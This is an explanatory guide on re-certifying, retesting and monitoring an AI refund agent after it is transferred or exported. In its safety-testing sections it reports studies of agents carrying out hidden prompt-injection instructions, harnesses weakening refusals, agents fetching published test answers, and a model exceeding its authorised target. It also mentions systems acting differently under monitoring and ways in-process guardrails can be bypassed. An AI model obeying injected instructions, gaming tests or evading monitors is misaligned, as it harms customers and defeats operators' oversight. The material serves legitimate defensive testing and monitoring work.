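A badge is easier to copy than an agent because it may be just an image on a web page or a line in the agent's description. Feng and colleagues propose storing the autonomy certificate in the agent's metadata, the descriptive information attached to it, so that other agents and developers can read it. Anyone who copied the metadata would also copy the certificate. They could then remove the refund agent's approval hold, rewrite its instructions and still display a certificate that only the original had earned.

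A digital signature proves that the issuer wrote the certificate and that nobody has changed the text. Both facts remain true of an exact copy attached to the wrong agent, so a signature does not prevent this.

Checking a public register helps with badges that somebody has made up. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, announced on 30 June 2026 that companies with AIUC-1 certification could add its trustmark to their entries in the Alliance's STAR Registry. Because the entry belongs to the company, it can confirm that the retailer has a certified agent, but not that the agent answering a customer's message is the certified one.

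Checking whether the certificate still covers the copy requires a link between the certificate and the running agent. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an agent's credential should refer to its Profile, so that a payment system could confirm which deployment was making a request. This check fails if the retailer gives the copy the original's payment key, because the payment system then can't tell the two apart.

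### Two precedents from older certification systems

The US and Canadian governments have long had to decide what happens when approved security software moves to a computer it wasn't tested on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly validate cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, under a standard called FIPS 140. Each certificate lists the operating environments in which a laboratory tested the module.

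The programme's guidance allows a vendor or user, under certain conditions, to move a validated software module to an environment that is not on the list. The module keeps its validation as long as nobody changes the code, but the programme does not claim that the module works correctly in the new environment.

This rule separates the product's formal status from the evidence that it works in its current environment, which a badge tends to combine. Issuers of agent certificates could do the same by listing the platforms on which they tested the agent and stating that they make no claim about any others.

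They should not copy the rest of the rule. Encryption has an exact specification, so the same key and data should produce the expected result on any suitable machine, and an encryption module can test itself against known answers when it starts. A refund agent may give different answers to the same request, and its decisions depend on a model, documents and tools that are often outside its code. Unchanged code is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent still behaves as certified than it is for an encryption module.

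The second precedent concerns changes that a manufacturer can foresee. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices that use AI. When a manufacturer applies to market a device, it can submit a plan in which it describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

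An agent's certificate could include a similar plan for export. The issuer might agree in advance that the refund agent can move to a named hosting service if the copy passes specified tests and the payment software blocks a $201 test refund. The retailer would then know before the move what it had to do to keep the certificate.

However, the FDA's plan covers changes that a manufacturer makes to its own device. An export can put a different organisation in charge, and an operator that calls a hosted model does not control when that model changes. Kovrr's *Change Control for AI Records That Survive an Audit*, a software vendor's blog post, argues that an organisation cannot approve a change in advance if nobody inside it initiates the change. Kovrr recommends contract terms that require notice of important model changes, fix the model version where the provider offers this, and let the customer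 test a new version before it becomes the default. The FDA also has legal powers over manufacturers, whereas a private certifier usually has only its contract.

### Applying the check to the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent's certificate names version 14, the exact model, the tools, the $200 hold and the platform's live scoring. An outside auditor issued it for 12 months, nine of which remain. If the agent gets a new model or host, or loses a tested control, the certificate is invalid until the auditor reassesses the agent. A change of owner requires only written notice.

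When the retailer transfers the agent to the buyer of one of its brands, the model, harness and host stay the same. The certificate still covers the agent if the retailer gives notice and the buyer keeps both the $200 hold and the live scoring switched on. If the buyer's payment software doesn't have the hold, the certificate no longer covers the agent, even though the agent's own files are identical.

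After a code export, a certificate whose terms mention hosting and monitoring no longer covers the copy, because the host has changed and the platform no longer scores the agent live. This is true even if the fingerprint matches perfectly and the copy uses the same hosted model. If the terms mentioned neither hosting nor monitoring, the verdict would be "cannot be determined".

The certificate no longer covers a fully self-hosted copy, even if the retailer kept the same model, because the host has changed.

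The answer would differ under other schemes. The table shows how their published terms and proposals would probably apply, but only an issuer could make a binding decision.

| Scheme | Transfer to the buyer | Code export | Full self-hosting with a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 (in use) | Cannot be determined until AIUC confirms how it treats the new owner | Cannot be determined until AIUC confirms how it treats the move | Very likely no longer covers, though AIUC would have to confirm |
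| Autonomy certificate (proposal) | Still covers, if the specifications and environment are unchanged | No longer covers while parcel tracking is missing; cannot be determined if only the servers differ | No longer covers |
| Agent Reliability Profile (proposal) | No longer covers, because the owner has changed | No longer covers, because the host has changed and the platform's controls have gone | No longer covers |

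The transfer produces three different verdicts for an unchanged agent, so the word "certified" is of little use to the buyer without the issuer's terms.

After the code export, the retailer should take the badge off the copy and leave it on the original. It can then write to the auditor, giving the copy's identifier and listing the differences. The letter could say, "The copy runs the same code and calls the same model, but it runs on our servers, uses new credentials and has no live scoring. Does the certificate cover it, and if not, what would you need to reassess?" If the retailer asked only "Is our agent still certified?", the auditor could truthfully answer yes about the original.

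If the auditor decides that a limited reassessment is enough, it will need results from tests of the copy itself, in the setting where the copy now runs.

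## Testing the agent again in its new setting

The retailer's main evidence about its refund agent is the 600-case test on the origin platform. After the code export, that result is a frozen evaluation, which is still useful as a baseline. But the exported copy runs under different software, with new credentials, and without the list of exceptions until someone restores it. OpenAI told customers who exported workflows from Agent Builder to test them in their own systems, and an operator leaving any other platform should do the same.

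### Why the old result may not hold

A copy can behave differently because it has a different model, harness, tool, data source or guardrail. The inventory should catch most missing parts, but a part can also be present and work differently. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes how a new model that inherits an older model's notes may interpret them differently, even though the agent starts normally, the database returns results and no error message appears.

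The error rate can also rise even if the agent hasn't changed, because customers send it different requests. Suppose 60 of the 600 test cases involved gift cards, and the agent got 6 of those wrong (10%) and 6 of the other 540 wrong (1.1%). If the retailer then transfers the agent to the buyer of a brand whose customers use gift cards for 30% of orders, the expected error rate rises from 2% to about 3.8%, or from 40 to 76 wrong decisions in every 2,000 requests.

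The choice of test questions can affect test results more than the choice of harness software. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), both directly and inside three harnesses. The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, and the harness explained 0.5%. An operator therefore needs test cases that resemble the requests the copy will receive.

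### The same model in a different harness

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. In the first harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is wider when both harnesses use the "high" setting, at 54.8% against 99.9%.

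ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, so neither score is evidence that Astra refuses harmful requests or respects its permissions. The effect would probably be smaller for a refund agent, which usually finishes in a few steps and has less to remember.

Scores like these are easy to misuse. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol's score came from the harness in which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol also did far better when its harness retained reasoning and condensed long conversations.

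Large differences also appear on more ordinary work. In *SpatialBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy at analysing biological data was 61.7%, 48.1% or 38.4%, depending on the harness. *ShellBench* (2026) tested eleven models in five harnesses on everyday tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, 8.2 points below its average across all five. Most of these studies use "harness" in the broad sense, so changing the harness often also changed the instructions and tool descriptions. Changing only the tools can also make a difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

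There is good reason to doubt some of these gaps, because an unchanged agent can score differently from one run to the next, and most published comparisons used only one run of each combination of model and harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three coding harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. On a set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points.

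But Liu and Han also found exceptions. With one model, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue replies that reached a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses on the hardest tasks. An operator can't tell in advance which of these cases an export will resemble. The best precaution is to run the original twice in addition to the copy, because the difference between the two original runs shows how much variation to expect from chance.

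### A different model, or the same model on another host

Full self-hosting often means changing the model, which is usually a larger change than replacing the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the range of estimated effects was 5.2 times as large between models as between harnesses.

Replacing a model can improve a system's answers or make them worse. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement, in a system that answers questions for customer-support staff in 5.3 million chats a month. The company kept the system and its instructions the same and compared each candidate model with the old one. On the company's own test questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored an estimated 12.8 points higher for correct answers, while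 Amazon's Nova Micro scored 9.3 points lower. On a public test set, Nova Micro was only 1.3 points behind, a gap that could have been chance. If the company had relied on the public questions, it could have missed how much worse Nova Micro did on its own.

Both of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models failed at an earlier stage because they couldn't consistently produce the output format that the rest of the system needed. That kind of failure takes little effort to find, so an operator should test for it first.

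The same model can behave differently on a new host. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running Kimi K2, a downloadable model, with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On a test of about 4,000 requests, the maker's service produced 1,286 successful tool calls and the self-hosted copy produced 218. The main cause was that the software left out the marker that shows where the model's reply should begin, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.

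Repairs raised the number of successful calls to about 1,000, but roughly a quarter of the copy's tool calls still failed validation. Sometimes the model called a tool that the request had not offered. The maker's service has a component that prevents this. The self-hosted set-up had no equivalent, so an operator who downloaded the model would have lost this safeguard even with the correct weights.

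These are early results from one engineer, and the faults may have since disappeared, but other hosts have had similar problems. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that some companies hosting open models cut replies short or allowed fewer words than they advertised. The maker of Kimi K2 now publishes a test suite for hosts, and its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Where a maker offers such a suite, it is worth running before testing the agent, because it can distinguish a faulty installation from a faulty agent.

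### Safety behaviour can change separately

The studies so far have mostly measured whether agents complete their tasks. A smaller group has measured what agents do when they should refuse or stop.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first without a harness and then inside five scientific harnesses. Each request had three attempts, and one harmful answer counted as a failure. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests without a harness. It failed on 20%, 24% and 72% inside three of the harnesses, while the other two changed little. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, did no worse inside any harness when given the plain requests, but an attack that adapted to its replies succeeded on 8% to 30% of requests inside the harnesses, compared with 2% without one. With only 50 requests, each one moves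 the result by 2 points, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 2% to 72% is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, studied a danger closer to the retailer's. They gave agents 128 ordinary tasks in which a document, message or web page contained a hidden instruction to do something unauthorised, and ran each task three times. The model GLM-5.2 carried out the hidden instruction in 54.7% of runs in one harness and 12.6% in another. It completed the legitimate task in 95.3% and 92.9% of runs respectively, so the two agents would have looked nearly equal in a test of task success alone. Across six models in the first harness, the share of runs in which the agent carried out the hidden instruction ranged from 31.2% to 80.9%.

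The same experiment shows why testers should score what an agent does instead of what it writes. In the first harness, GLM-5.2 pointed out a security risk in 92.2% of runs and carried out the hidden instruction in 54.7%, so it must have done both in at least 46.9%.

Gringras's results are more reassuring on average. Two of the three harnesses changed safety scores by less than 2 points, a limit he had set before the experiment. The third, which split each question among several model calls, lowered them by 7.3 points. Part of that drop came from how he measured safety, because splitting the questions left some calls without the multiple-choice options they needed. There were also large differences between models that the average doesn't show. On a test of whether models flatter users by agreeing with them, the third harness lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by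 18.8.

A new model can also make an agent safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards of the released product, and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, so it is weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

Together, these experiments show that an operator cannot infer the copy's safety from the model's reputation, the original's results, or the copy's success at its ordinary work.

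### Preparing the test

Retesting starts before the operator leaves the origin platform, because the tests may be stored there. When OpenAI was closing Evals, customers could easily save the wrong file. According to a reply in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one type of export held only the results of a finished run. To repeat the test, customers also needed the instructions, the cases and the conditions for passing. OpenAI published a guide to recreating these by hand in Promptfoo.

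A results file that records the outcome of each case is still worth keeping, because the operator can use it to compare the copy with the original even after the original is gone. The operator should also save the reasons behind the tests. Effloow Lab, a developer blog, suggests recording where the cases came from, which versions of the instructions the team rejected, who approves risky actions and which failures would block a release.

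With the material saved, the retailer can prepare its test in this order.

1. Collect two sets of cases. The saved cases show whether behaviour has changed. Fresh cases from recent requests show how the agent handles current customers, and nobody has adjusted its instructions to pass them.
2. Add cases that the agent should refuse or pass to a person, such as a customer claiming a refund on somebody else's order. Each should have a legitimate request that looks similar, because an agent that refused everyone would otherwise pass.
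3. Write down how to score each case. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* suggests checking whether the agent picked the right tool, handed over when it should have and broke any instruction or safety policy. For a refund, the best evidence is the amount that reached the test account.
4. Decide how much worse the copy may be.
5. Run the original and the copy on the same cases, resetting the test accounts and the agent's memory before each one. If the original has already refunded an order, the copy will correctly refuse to refund it again.

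Scoring needs particular care when another model does it. Casey and colleagues compared five automatic scoring methods with human judgements. On the company's own questions, even the best method marked an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers as correct. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword search would have changed four of five findings. The retailer's staff should score a sample by hand and check how often their scores differ from the automatic ones.

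The copy must also be unable to look up the answers. In early runs where Liu and Han allowed internet access, agents using two families of models downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the connection. A refund agent that can search the company's files might similarly find the spreadsheet of correct decisions.

The retailer must set the acceptable loss before it sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a limit that the copy has already met. Researchers often fix such limits in advance. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) treated two results as equivalent only if the data ruled out a difference of 5 points or more, and *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) allowed a new way of managing memory to lower accuracy by at most 3 points. Neither figure would suit every business, so the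 retailer should base its limit on the cost of an error. For example, if it handles 2,000 requests a day and can tolerate 30 more wrong decisions, the limit is 1.5 points.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose first that the original is no longer available, and the retailer hasn't noticed that the copy is missing the list of exceptions. The retailer collects 600 new cases and runs the copy on them. The copy makes 30 errors (5%). The original made 12 errors (2%) on the old cases.

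The increase is 3 points, but a different selection of cases would have given a somewhat different answer. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. To get it, the retailer first calculates the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 600 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 600) ≈ 0.0106, or 1.06 points

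The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about 0.9 to 5.1 points. The copy therefore very likely makes between 18 and 102 more wrong decisions a day on these cases.

If the retailer had run only 100 fresh cases and found 5 errors, the copy's error rate would still be 5%, but the interval for the difference from the original would widen to about -1.4 to 7.4 points. The copy could be slightly better than the original, or it could make more than four times as many errors. Reporting that the test "found no significant difference" would be accurate but misleading, because the test was too small to show whether the copy was better or worse.

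Both tests have another weakness. The original and the copy worked on different cases, so the fresh cases may simply have been harder. If the original still runs, the retailer can fix this by giving both versions the same 600 cases. The results might look like this.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 564 | 24 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 6 |

The totals are again 12 errors for the original and 30 for the copy, but the calculation is different because the earlier formula assumes that the two sets of results are independent. Here, both versions are likely to fail on a confusing request. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) sets out the standard method for paired tests and explains that cases on which two versions agree provide no evidence about which is better. The original and the copy agree on 570 cases, so the evidence comes from the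 30 on which they differ.

If the two versions were equally good, those 30 cases should split roughly evenly, like tosses of a coin. A split as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests. The standard error is now:

√(24 + 6 − (24 − 6)² / 600) / 600 ≈ 0.0090, or 0.90 points

This gives an interval from about 1.2 to 4.8 points, narrower than before, even though the copy handled the same number of cases. The retailer can make this calculation only if it has kept the result of every case, because it cannot tell from the totals of 12 and 30 how many errors the two versions shared.

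Pairing also usually reduces the number of cases needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 5%, the retailer would need about 585 cases for each version if the two versions ran different cases. If both ran the same cases and disagreed on 5% of them, it would need about 430. In Kotawala's comparison of 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the unpaired method needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired method. The reduction is smaller if the two versions tend to fail on unrelated cases.

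The retailer set its limit at 1.5 points, so the copy should pass only if the whole interval lies below that. The interval's upper end is 4.8 points, so the copy fails. The retailer reviews the 24 cases that only the copy got wrong, finds that 18 involve exceptions to the returns policy, and restores the list.

The retailer then runs both versions on another 600 cases, because a repair tested only on the cases that exposed the fault may not work on others. This time each version makes 12 errors, 6 of them on the same cases. The difference in error rates is zero, with an interval from about -1.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the copy passes. If the limit had been 1 point, the copy would have narrowly failed, and the retailer would have needed to test more cases.

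### What 300 clean runs can prove

Some failures are unacceptable even once in a test, such as the agent paying a refund because a customer's message contains a hidden instruction. Suppose the retailer sends the copy 300 such messages and it resists every one.

After 300 clean runs in a row, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the copy's failure rate is no higher than about 1%. If the copy failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Any lower failure rate could easily have gone unnoticed. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of the limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

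A 1% failure rate could still matter. If 50 of the 2,000 daily requests contained a hidden instruction, the agent would make a wrongful payment about every two days.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Three hundred versions of the same trick, with only the customer's name changed, might amount to little more than one test. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. Lee and colleagues found that one harness raised GPT-5.5's failure rate by 4 percentage points when they made harmful requests directly, and by 58 percentage points, from 2% to 60%, when an attacker adapted each request to the previous reply. If the retailer's 300 messages were fixed in advance, its clean result would be poor evidence of how the agent would handle a persistent fraudster.

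The approval hold needs a different approach, because ordinary software enforces it and should act the same way every time. One attempt at exactly $200, along with the $201 test refund from the inventory, will show whether the limit is in the right place. Repeating the pair 300 times would add very little. It is more useful to look for ways around the hold, such as two $150 refunds on one order or $250 in store credit. The retailer should also use the copy's credentials to try actions that ought to be impossible, such as opening the orders of a brand it has sold.

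### Recording the configuration

A test result is useful later only if the operator knows exactly what produced it. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compared harnesses on medical tasks, kept the model version, the software serving it, the amount of text it could take in and the time limit the same throughout. An operator may be unable to keep all of these the same after an export, but can at least record them. For the refund agent, the record should include:

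- the exact model version, its host, and the settings for reasoning and reply length
- the version of the harness and of any software serving the model
- the full text of the instructions and tool descriptions
- the documents attached, with their dates, and the contents of memory at the start
- the permissions, guardrails and approval limits in force
- the cases, the scoring rules, the date and the result of every case

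Wherever possible, these details should come from the traces of the test rather than from the intended settings. Epoch AI found that when it reached one host through an intermediary service, the host did not receive the correct reasoning setting. The model performed the same whether the requested setting was low, medium or high, so a record of the requested settings would have been wrong for two of the three.

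The record also shows when the new result has itself become a frozen evaluation. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the logic connecting them changes. The retailer could also repeat them when its documents, guardrails or mix of requests changes. After a small change, such as a new return deadline for one type of product, it might start with the cases involving that product and the tests of refusals and permissions, but a new model version calls for the full set.

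## Rebuilding the monitoring

A copy that passes its tests can still start making mistakes a month later, when customers ask about something new or a document goes out of date. Monitoring on the origin platform might have caught these mistakes. After a code export or full self-hosting, the operator has to rebuild that monitoring, and it helps to know first what the platform was doing.

### What a hosted monitor does

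Google Cloud's online monitors work in a loop of three steps, typically every ten minutes.

1. The monitor takes a sample of recent traces from the customer's logs. The customer can narrow the sample, for example to unusually long runs.
2. Google's evaluation service scores each sampled trace on the measures the customer has chosen.
3. The monitor writes the results back to the logs and sends the scores to a dashboard, which charts them over time. Staff can also open a single trace and read the reason for its score.

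The loop scores actions the agent has already taken, so it can reveal a wrong refund but can't prevent one. Customers can cap the number of traces per run to control costs, but this reduces coverage at busy times. On a sale day with 20,000 requests, about 139 would arrive every ten minutes. A 5% sample would include about seven of them, but a cap of two would reduce the share scored to 1.4%.

After a transfer, the new owner should check that a monitor is running. Customers can pause a monitor without deleting it, so one that appears in a list may not be running.

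### What the provider still sees

After a code export, the provider still receives model calls, but these can misrepresent what the tools did. Suppose the model proposes an $80 refund, and a fault in the retailer's code sends the payment twice. If the code then returns only "success" to the model, the provider's records will show one refund, and only the retailer's own records can show that two were sent.

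How much data the provider keeps depends on the model and on how the operator reaches it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for certain powerful models. An operator may instead reach a model through a cloud company, which does the monitoring itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes this arrangement for two Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for hosting models.

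| Route to the model | What the provider keeps by default | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Approved customers can have their content left out |
| Anthropic's API, most models | No conversation content | Up to two years for content that automated systems flag |
| Anthropic's API, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families | Conversation content for 30 days | Zero retention only if Anthropic authorises it |
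| Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 through Bedrock | All traffic for up to 30 days, held by AWS | AWS staff may review flagged traffic; AWS does not share it with Anthropic |
| Full self-hosting | Nothing | The provider has no view of the agent |

An operator that arranges for a provider to keep less data also takes on more of the monitoring. OpenAI makes customers with reduced logging responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Zero retention can also weaken the provider's own checks. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction alone, but some risks appear only across several, such as an agent continuing to act after someone has told it to stop. OpenAI has developed automated checks that cover multiple interactions without letting its staff read the content.

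Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar scheme, which the company planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software searches it for serious misuse, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. The customer then has to assign people to handle those warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

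Anthropic's software looks for activity such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Detecting stolen credentials could help the retailer if somebody stole the copy's key to the model. Neither company's scheme is meant to catch an agent misreading a returns policy, and neither is ordinary abuse detection.

### Recording what the copy does

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, collects the difficulties of this work. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and concludes that established practices barely exist yet. The report doesn't measure how common each difficulty is, but it is a good guide to what an operator should expect.

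The operator should start by recording traces in a common format, usually OpenTelemetry, an open standard for describing what software did and sending the record to another system. Google's monitors require it. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a package for building agents, can use it to send records of tool calls, request times and failures to a commercial monitoring service or to a collector the operator runs. Using the standard should make it easier to change monitoring products later.

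A trace can follow the standard and still lack useful information such as message text, which customers who build agents with Google Cloud's development kit have to turn on recording for. The setting that turns on the fields for AI systems has "experimental" in its name, so those fields may change, and the operator should check them after updating the software.

Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that logging is difficult when a system's parts run in different places. The refund agent has this problem after its code export, because the model's reply, the approval and the payment may each end up in a different log. The retailer can connect these records by giving every request a reference number and passing it to each system. To test this, it can make a $5 refund on a test account and check that one search for its reference number finds every step, including any guardrail decision.

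It should also compare the traces with the payment records every day. If the payment software shows 1,400 refunds and the traces show 1,350, the copy or something using its credentials has made 50 refunds that no review of traces could find.

Traces contain customers' names, orders and complaints. Rao and colleagues list the risk to privacy as a barrier to monitoring. The retailer can limit access, mask payment details and delete old traces, but it should consider refund disputes when deciding how long to keep traces. If it deletes them after 30 days, it will have none to consult when a customer disputes a refund after 60.

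### Choosing what to check

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and wider effects on society. A small operator won't cover all six equally, but the list helps it spot any it has overlooked.

Workshop participants warned about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where information is easiest to find. For the refund agent, response times and running costs are easy to measure. Checking whether the customer was entitled to the money is much harder, because somebody has to establish the right answer. Participants said that people tend to ignore customer surveys or answer only when unhappy, so surveys would rarely reveal an overpayment.

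The retailer should therefore start with the failures it cares about and choose a check for each. When a rule is exact, software can check every request, leaving staff free for decisions that need judgement.

| Possible failure | Check | Share checked | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund exceeds the price paid | Payment software compares the two amounts | All refunds | Payments manager |
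| The copy misreads the returns policy | Staff review the decision against the full policy | 2% of decisions, chosen at random | Head of customer service |
| The copy stops using the list of exceptions | Software counts successful look-ups each day | All traces | Engineer on call |
| A customer's message contains a hidden instruction | Software screens messages and looks for unusual payments | All requests | Security team |
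| Traces stop arriving | Software compares traces with payment records | All refunds, every day | Engineer on call |

Most of these checks rely on payment records or tool results rather than the copy's own account of its work, because a payment record is harder to distort than an agent's explanation. Rao and colleagues also note that some AI systems appear to behave differently when somebody is monitoring them.

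### Approvals, alerts and the off switch

A person should approve actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, within the limits of what staff can review properly. Suppose the retailer requires approval for refunds above $200, and these make up 5% of the copy's requests. Staff would review 100 requests a day, which would take a little over three hours at two minutes each. If the retailer lowered the threshold to $50 and 60% of requests then needed approval, reviews would take 40 hours of staff time a day.

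Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that reviewers with too much to read in too little time may approve actions without properly checking them. They add that approving one action doesn't show that the earlier steps were acceptable. The approval screen for a $220 refund should therefore show the order, the relevant policy clause and any earlier refunds to the same customer.

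Every alert needs a named recipient, a deputy and a deadline for responding. If the copy is making 60 extra wrong decisions a day, it will make nearly 160 while an alert waits from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The plan should list what the recipient may do without asking anyone else, such as sending all requests about one type of product to staff while the rest of the service continues.

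The retailer must also test the off switch before launch. The switch should end the process or block its payments from outside, not just tell the model to stop (cancelling the copy's credentials is a useful second method). The person who would use it at a weekend should start several test refunds, switch the agent off partway through and record three things:

- how long it takes until the last payment goes out
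- whether unfinished refunds are lost, completed or paid twice when the agent restarts
- where new requests go while the agent is off

About 83 requests arrive in an average hour. If staff can't handle that many, the retailer needs a queue and a message telling customers to expect a delay. Otherwise the person on call may hesitate to use the switch.

### Guardrails inside and outside the agent

A guardrail can run inside the agent's process or in a separate service that the agent must go through before it acts. A guardrail inside the process runs quickly and uses few resources. It has direct access to the agent's draft reply and stored notes, it adds no second system to maintain, and an export is more likely to include it.

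Anyone who changes the agent's program can also remove the guardrail built into it, perhaps by accident. Kaptein and colleagues argue that an operator can't audit, update or enforce such a guardrail independently of the agent, and that an agent able to write code could in principle bypass it. They add that most business agents can't run code without restrictions. If the refund agent can only call a few fixed tools, someone accidentally removing the guardrail is probably a greater danger than the agent bypassing it.

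*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case against control software that shares a process with the agent. It cites the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft describes as "application-level governance" without claiming the stronger isolation that an operating system can provide. Both papers argue from design. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and Zou and colleagues are proposing their own system, so neither paper is good evidence of how often in-process guardrails fail in practice.

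A separate service can apply one rule to many agents. If the retailer had ten agents and lowered its approval limit to $150, it would change one setting in the shared service, whereas it would have to change ten programs if the guardrails ran inside the agents' processes.

The service can also keep a history of each run, which helps when two permitted actions are harmful together. The refund agent may open a customer's account and may send an email, but it must not email one customer's account details to another. Ordinary access permissions allow both actions and usually don't depend on their order. If the service has recorded that the agent opened one customer's account, it can block a later email to a different customer.

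The operator has to run and secure this service, and each check adds a delay. If a check takes a fifth of a second and a refund involves six actions, the customer waits 1.2 seconds longer. That hardly matters for a refund but might in a telephone conversation. A faulty rule can also stop every agent at once.

The retailer has to decide in advance what the agent will do when the monitoring service fails. In an hour-long outage, the retailer can hold about 83 requests until the service returns, or let the agent handle them without the check. Holding them is sensible for payments, because a late refund is easier to put right than money sent to a fraudster. If the check is on the tone of a reply, continuing without it would do little harm.

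The refund agent should have checks both inside and outside its own code. The $200 hold and the limits on customer data belong outside, while checks for a missing order number or a rude reply can stay inside. The outside check works only if the agent cannot bypass it, so only the service that runs the check should hold the payment key. If the agent also held the key, a fault in its code could send a payment without that check.

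### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to monitor. The number of decisions checked matters more than how often the checks run. Google's loop runs every ten minutes, but the refund agent receives only about 14 requests in that time. A 5% sample contains fewer than one of them on average, so detecting a modest rise in errors would take many runs.

Suppose staff review a random 2% of the copy's decisions. That is 40 a day, or 280 a week, and takes two hours a day at three minutes each. If the copy's error rate is 2%, they should find an average of 5.6 errors a week, but the number will vary by chance. The retailer sets an alarm for any week with 11 or more errors.

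The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of occasional events, gives the chance of reaching that number. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the alarm would go off falsely in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the rate rose to 5%, staff would expect to find 14 errors a week, and the alarm would have about an 82% chance of going off in the first week. By the end of that week, the copy would have made about 420 extra wrong decisions.

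The retailer could set the alarm at 9 errors instead. The alarm would then catch the rise in the first week about 94% of the time, but it would also go off falsely in about 11% of weeks, or roughly six times a year. After investigating that many false alarms, staff may take later ones less seriously.

A smaller rise in the error rate can do more damage before anyone notices. If the rate went from 2% to 3%, an alarm set at 11 would have only a 23% chance of sounding each week. It would take more than four weeks on average to sound, and the copy would make about 620 extra wrong decisions in that time. The rise to 5% would cause about 510 on average, because the alarm would usually sound in the first week.

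These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error. Rao and colleagues report that reliable answers to check against are often missing, late or expensive to obtain. If the retailer's staff noticed only four out of five errors, the chance of catching the rise to 5% in the first week would fall from 82% to about 56%.

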